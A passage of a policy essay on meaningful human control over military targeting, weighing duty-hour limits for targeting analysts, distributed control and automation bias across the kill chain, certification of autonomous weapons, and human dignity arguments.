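| Time at the controls | 8 or 9 hours, depending on the start |
| Rest before duty | 10 hours, including the chance of 8 hours' uninterrupted sleep |
| Flight duty in any 7 days | 60 hours |
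| Continuous time off in any 7 days | 30 hours |

Pilots must also declare themselves fit before each flight, and an airline may not let a pilot who reports being too fatigued continue on duty. In unforeseen circumstances, a captain and an airline can agree to extend a duty period by up to two hours, but the airline must report any extension of more than 30 minutes to the regulator within ten days.

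Two features of the limit would transfer well to a targeting cell. It is shorter at night, and it shrinks as the number of flights rises, because each take-off and landing is demanding. For an analyst, the number of targets reviewed would replace the number of flights, perhaps with extra weight for strikes that put many civilians at risk. A unit would therefore have to log when each analyst last had a chance to sleep, when the shift began, and how many decisions the analyst had made since.

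It would also have to log the minutes left for each decision after other duties, because a rested analyst facing a queue of 60 targets can still have no time to judge any of them. Aviation rules have no close counterpart, since a pilot who needs more time can usually hold or divert.

A cap on hours alone would not guarantee enough staff. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. With a 60-hour limit, 2.8 people per seat would be enough to cover those hours, so 84 people could fill 30 seats. The Predator squadron at Nellis had more than twice as many people per seat and was still chronically tired. An army would also need a minimum staffing figure that allows for leave, training, illness and days off.

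The right workload limits for targeting are unknown. Experiments with reviewers do not show whether judgement fails after 60 decisions or 200, and limits copied from cockpits could be too loose for people who stare at similar images all night. Planted errors, which are used to test airport screeners, could supply the missing evidence. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* treats the workforce's contribution to safety as measurable and recommends building up data on it. Armies could do the same, starting with provisional limits and tightening or relaxing them as results come in.

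Commanders would object that enemy action can make a roster impossible to keep. That is a good argument for allowing waivers, but not for having no limit. Airlines can exceed their limits too, but they must report it, so the regulator can see which of them do it habitually. If a commander had to sign for every reviewer kept on past the limit, an investigator could later compare those reviewers' errors with everyone else's. That evidence is missing from Uruzgan, Gaza and Minab.

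### Time, information and the power to refuse

Duty limits fit best with the view of Sharkey and Article 36 that each attack needs a person who can deliberate. On this view, operators should be guaranteed time, relevant evidence and a real ability to refuse, because whoever makes the last decision is often the only one who can notice that the situation has changed. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which nobody further up had reported.

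Civil authorities are moving in the same direction. In September 2026 the British Parliament's human rights committee concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" in automated decision-making, and that reviewers must be informed and independent enough to form their own view. Tom Crick, a computer scientist and government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds a condition from engineering. He argues in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have. An officer whose superiors shout for more targets may meet the committee's standard but lack the permission or power that Crick requires.

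The experiments partly support this position. The students in Berlin could compensate for their sleepiness because they had the evidence and a few extra seconds to check it. Guaranteed time and information may therefore protect judgement even when an operator is tired. Rest alone does much less for an operator who is allowed only to check that a voice is male.

The obvious difficulty is missile defence, where a crew with ten seconds to act cannot be guaranteed five minutes, and a rule that demanded it would get people killed. Supporters can answer that such cases are rarer than military planners suggest. Suspected militants at home with their families and a building on an old target list posed no threat within the minute. The guarantee could apply by default, with an exception for incoming fire, and a commander claiming the exception would have to show that the enemy, not a production quota,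 had set the deadline.

A second objection is that strict demands on the operator create someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. If the rules state that the operator had time, evidence and a veto, the designer and the general can blame the operator when a strike goes wrong. The risk is real, but it comes from claiming that operators have these things when they don't. An operator would be harder to blame if a log recorded 14 hours on duty and nine seconds per decision.

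### Control before the final decision

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch scholar of military targeting, thinks the debate focuses too much on the last person in the chain. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof describes control as spread across a targeting process involving many people. In the American and NATO process, commanders set objectives, staff develop and prioritise targets, others match weapons to them, a commander decides, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result. A pilot who releases a guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates supplied by planners may know very little about what is underneath. Armed forces have worked this way for decades without concluding that nobody was in control.

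On this view, a tired operator weakens one safeguard among several. A well-run force would already have checked the database, set cautious rules, tested the software and briefed the crew, so one operator's fatigue would seldom determine whether civilians die.

The accidents support this view better than they support a focus on the console. Most of what went wrong in the Tornado shootdown happened before the Patriot crew decided to fire, and at Minab the wrong label had been in a database for years. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET paper by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, sorts the causes of automation bias into three tiers: the user, the technical design and the organisation. It compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that doctrine, training and certification can build in the bias. More sleep for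 the crew would not correct these organisational causes.

Spreading control more widely helps only if people at the earlier stages have duties of their own, and the UN text became weaker on this point during 2026. The December draft had asked for human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life and applied its prohibitions to design and development as well as use. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep the provisions on testing and predictability, which it considered essential to making human control meaningful. States removed the references to design, development and predictability in early September. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) found that the resulting framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop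 these systems.

A government could still impose such duties at home through contracts and legal reviews. But if a state calls the operator just one safeguard among several and then resists binding rules for designers, it takes responsibility away from the operator without assigning it to anyone else.

People also cannot settle everything in advance. A family may move into an arms store after planners have assessed it, so somebody still has to check the site shortly before the attack.

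### When each stage relies on the others

The most serious problem with spreading control is that people at each stage may become less careful because they rely on the others. Engineers accept a higher error rate because a person will review the output. The reviewer approves quickly because engineers tested the software and lawyers cleared the rules. The target can then go unchecked even though everyone involved can truthfully say the system has several checks.

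A data science chief in Israeli signals intelligence stressed that people made the final decisions when using Lavender, but those making the decisions said the army expected them to rely on the software. Before Minab, the warnings about old intelligence depended on somebody checking later, but commanders bypassed them and relied on the database.

Suppose 1,000 wrong targets enter a process with three stages: intelligence staff, planners and an operator.

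| How the stages work | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|
| One careful check that catches 80% | 200 |
| Three independent checks that each catch 80% | 8 |
| Three relaxed checks that each catch 30% | 343 |
| Three careful checks, but 100 errors come from a database entry they all trust | About 107 |

Three careful checks are far better than one, but three checks that each catch less than about 42 percent of errors are worse than a single careful one. If relying on each other pushes reviewers at every stage below that rate, the force would do better with one person who knows that nobody else will look. The last row is more like Minab, where adding reviewers who all consulted the same record would have achieved little.

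Experimental evidence suggests the worry is reasonable. In 2000 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews on simulated flights with automated aids. Crews were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction and to miss an event that the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. The experiment did not show why the second person failed to help, and pairs in a simulator differ from departments in a headquarters. Still, the results count against assuming that a second signature halves the errors. The AI Act's rule for biometric matches is better designed in this respect, because it requires two people to verify the match separately.

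The objection does not defeat Ekelhof's position, but an army would have to measure how many errors each stage catches when the people in it cannot rely on anyone else, not just count the stages on an organisation chart. It could, for instance, plant errors separately in the intelligence files, the plans and the operator's queue, and it should not count a stage that catches almost nothing as a safeguard.

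It would help if the people at each stage answered a different question using different evidence. Intelligence staff could certify what a building is used for and when someone last checked. Lawyers could use that record to assess the expected harm. The operator would then not have to repeat their work in 20 seconds, and could concentrate on whether anything in the current picture contradicts it. Earlier approvals would not be evidence on that point, because the people who gave them would have answered different questions.

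In September, the UN chair drew a related distinction between the personnel who exercise control over a system and the broader chain of command, according to a UN transcript. The distinction is useful if it leads to separate duties, but it would do harm if each group took it as a reason to leave the checking to the other.

### Certified autonomy

Mary Cummings, the engineer whose missile-directing experiment Sharkey cited against human approval of computer choices, draws a different lesson from human weakness. People tire, panic and misread instruments, so for some tasks it may be sensible to prove that a machine performs better and then let it work. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019) proposes that people would still decide what a weapon is for and whether it has passed demanding tests, but nobody would have to approve each shot.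 Trabucco's complaint that a compulsory human act sacrifices speed also weighs against requiring approval, but it does not by itself establish that a machine is safe.

Cummings distinguishes tasks by the kind of reasoning they need. Machines do well at skilled, repetitive control and at following clear rules, while people are better when a situation is uncertain and calls for knowledge or experience. Intercepting a missile with a known flight path is close to the kind of task that suits machines. Deciding whether a man who keeps changing his phone is a militant is clearly a task better suited to people, however much data the software has.

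The Pentagon's directive already treats narrow defensive tasks more leniently, exempting from senior-level review certain operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles against objects arriving too fast or in too great a number. The Red Cross would set tighter limits, banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Such targets stay military, while a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the afternoon.

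Certification would need a very large number of trials. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a given mistake less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 representative trials without that mistake. Even that standard could be far too weak. Over the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 invasion, one mistake in 1,000 would have meant about 41 false missile alarms. Showing a rate below one in 41,000 at the same confidence level would take roughly 123,000 trials without an error. Simulation can supply that many trials, but the certificate's reliability would then depend on how accurately the simulation represents real conditions.

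The main difficulty is making tests "representative". Patriot's automatic mode, inherited from a nuclear missile defence, failed among friendly aircraft. Mexico argued at the UN talks that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to a UN transcript. An enemy would also study a certified weapon and look for conditions that the testers had left out. After a major software update, a certificate for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. The June draft had called for a review of modifications that affect targeting, but the final report left this out.

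The delegates' dispute over predictability was in effect about whether certification is possible. Turkey said that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Russia, India and Israel found "explainability" and "traceability" unclear, and the University of Nottingham's representative then offered working definitions. One defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Certifiers and accident investigators would both need those records. A state that drops the traceability requirement can't then rely on certification as its reason for doing without the operator.

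Certification would not solve the problem of fatigue either, because people still have to supervise the weapon and take over when it fails. The Berlin students who had used the more automated software struggled to work by hand at night after the experimenters removed it. A certificate would therefore also have to cover how many systems each crew member watches, how often they practise without automation, and how long they have been awake when the automation fails.

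### Human choice for its own sake

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky hold that human choice matters even if machines perform better. They are concerned with who decides that somebody should die, so on their view, certifying that a weapon makes fewer mistaken strikes would not settle whether to remove the human operator.

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who helped spread the phrase "meaningful control", argued in 2013 that no one should be killed unless another human being has considered whether to do it, because otherwise the victim is treated as an object to be processed. A person can also show mercy, for example by sparing an enemy fighter who is asleep or bathing, even though the law permits the attack. A machine that perfectly followed the law would attack whenever the law allowed it. A population that must find people willing to make such choices may also be slower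 to go to war, though armies recruit drone crews easily, which suggests that this restraint is limited.

The obvious reply is that preserving dignity does not make up for additional deaths. If a machine wrongly killed three protected people in 1,000 attacks and human judgement killed five, insisting on human judgement would lead to two more deaths. Being killed by a frightened or vengeful soldier is also not obviously more dignified than being killed by a machine. The dignity argument does not apply to weapons that only intercept missiles, because destroying a missile does not involve a choice to kill anyone.

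An army using a decision-support system does not have to choose between the machine and the person, as that comparison assumes. The software proposes targets and the person can only reject them, so the person cannot add a wrong one. The veto may take time and spare some lawful targets, which matters much more when a missile is incoming than when a suspect is asleep at home. For most planned strikes, the right comparison is therefore between a machine alone and the same machine with a person who can stop it.

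Those who value human choice for its own sake should also care about operators' sleep, their quotas and how many seconds they have for each decision. An approval given out of habit at the end of a double shift involves little choice, even though a human formally gives it. An officer ordered to accept the list has even less choice, however well rested. The human choice that Shany and Shereshevsky defend depends on the same time, evidence and freedom to refuse that Sharkey and Article 36 demand for the sake of accuracy.

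The veto also keeps its advantage only while the list stays equally good. If commanders lower the software's threshold because a person will check every name, that person may reject only some of a much larger number of wrong targets, and more civilians could die than under the stricter threshold with no reviewer.
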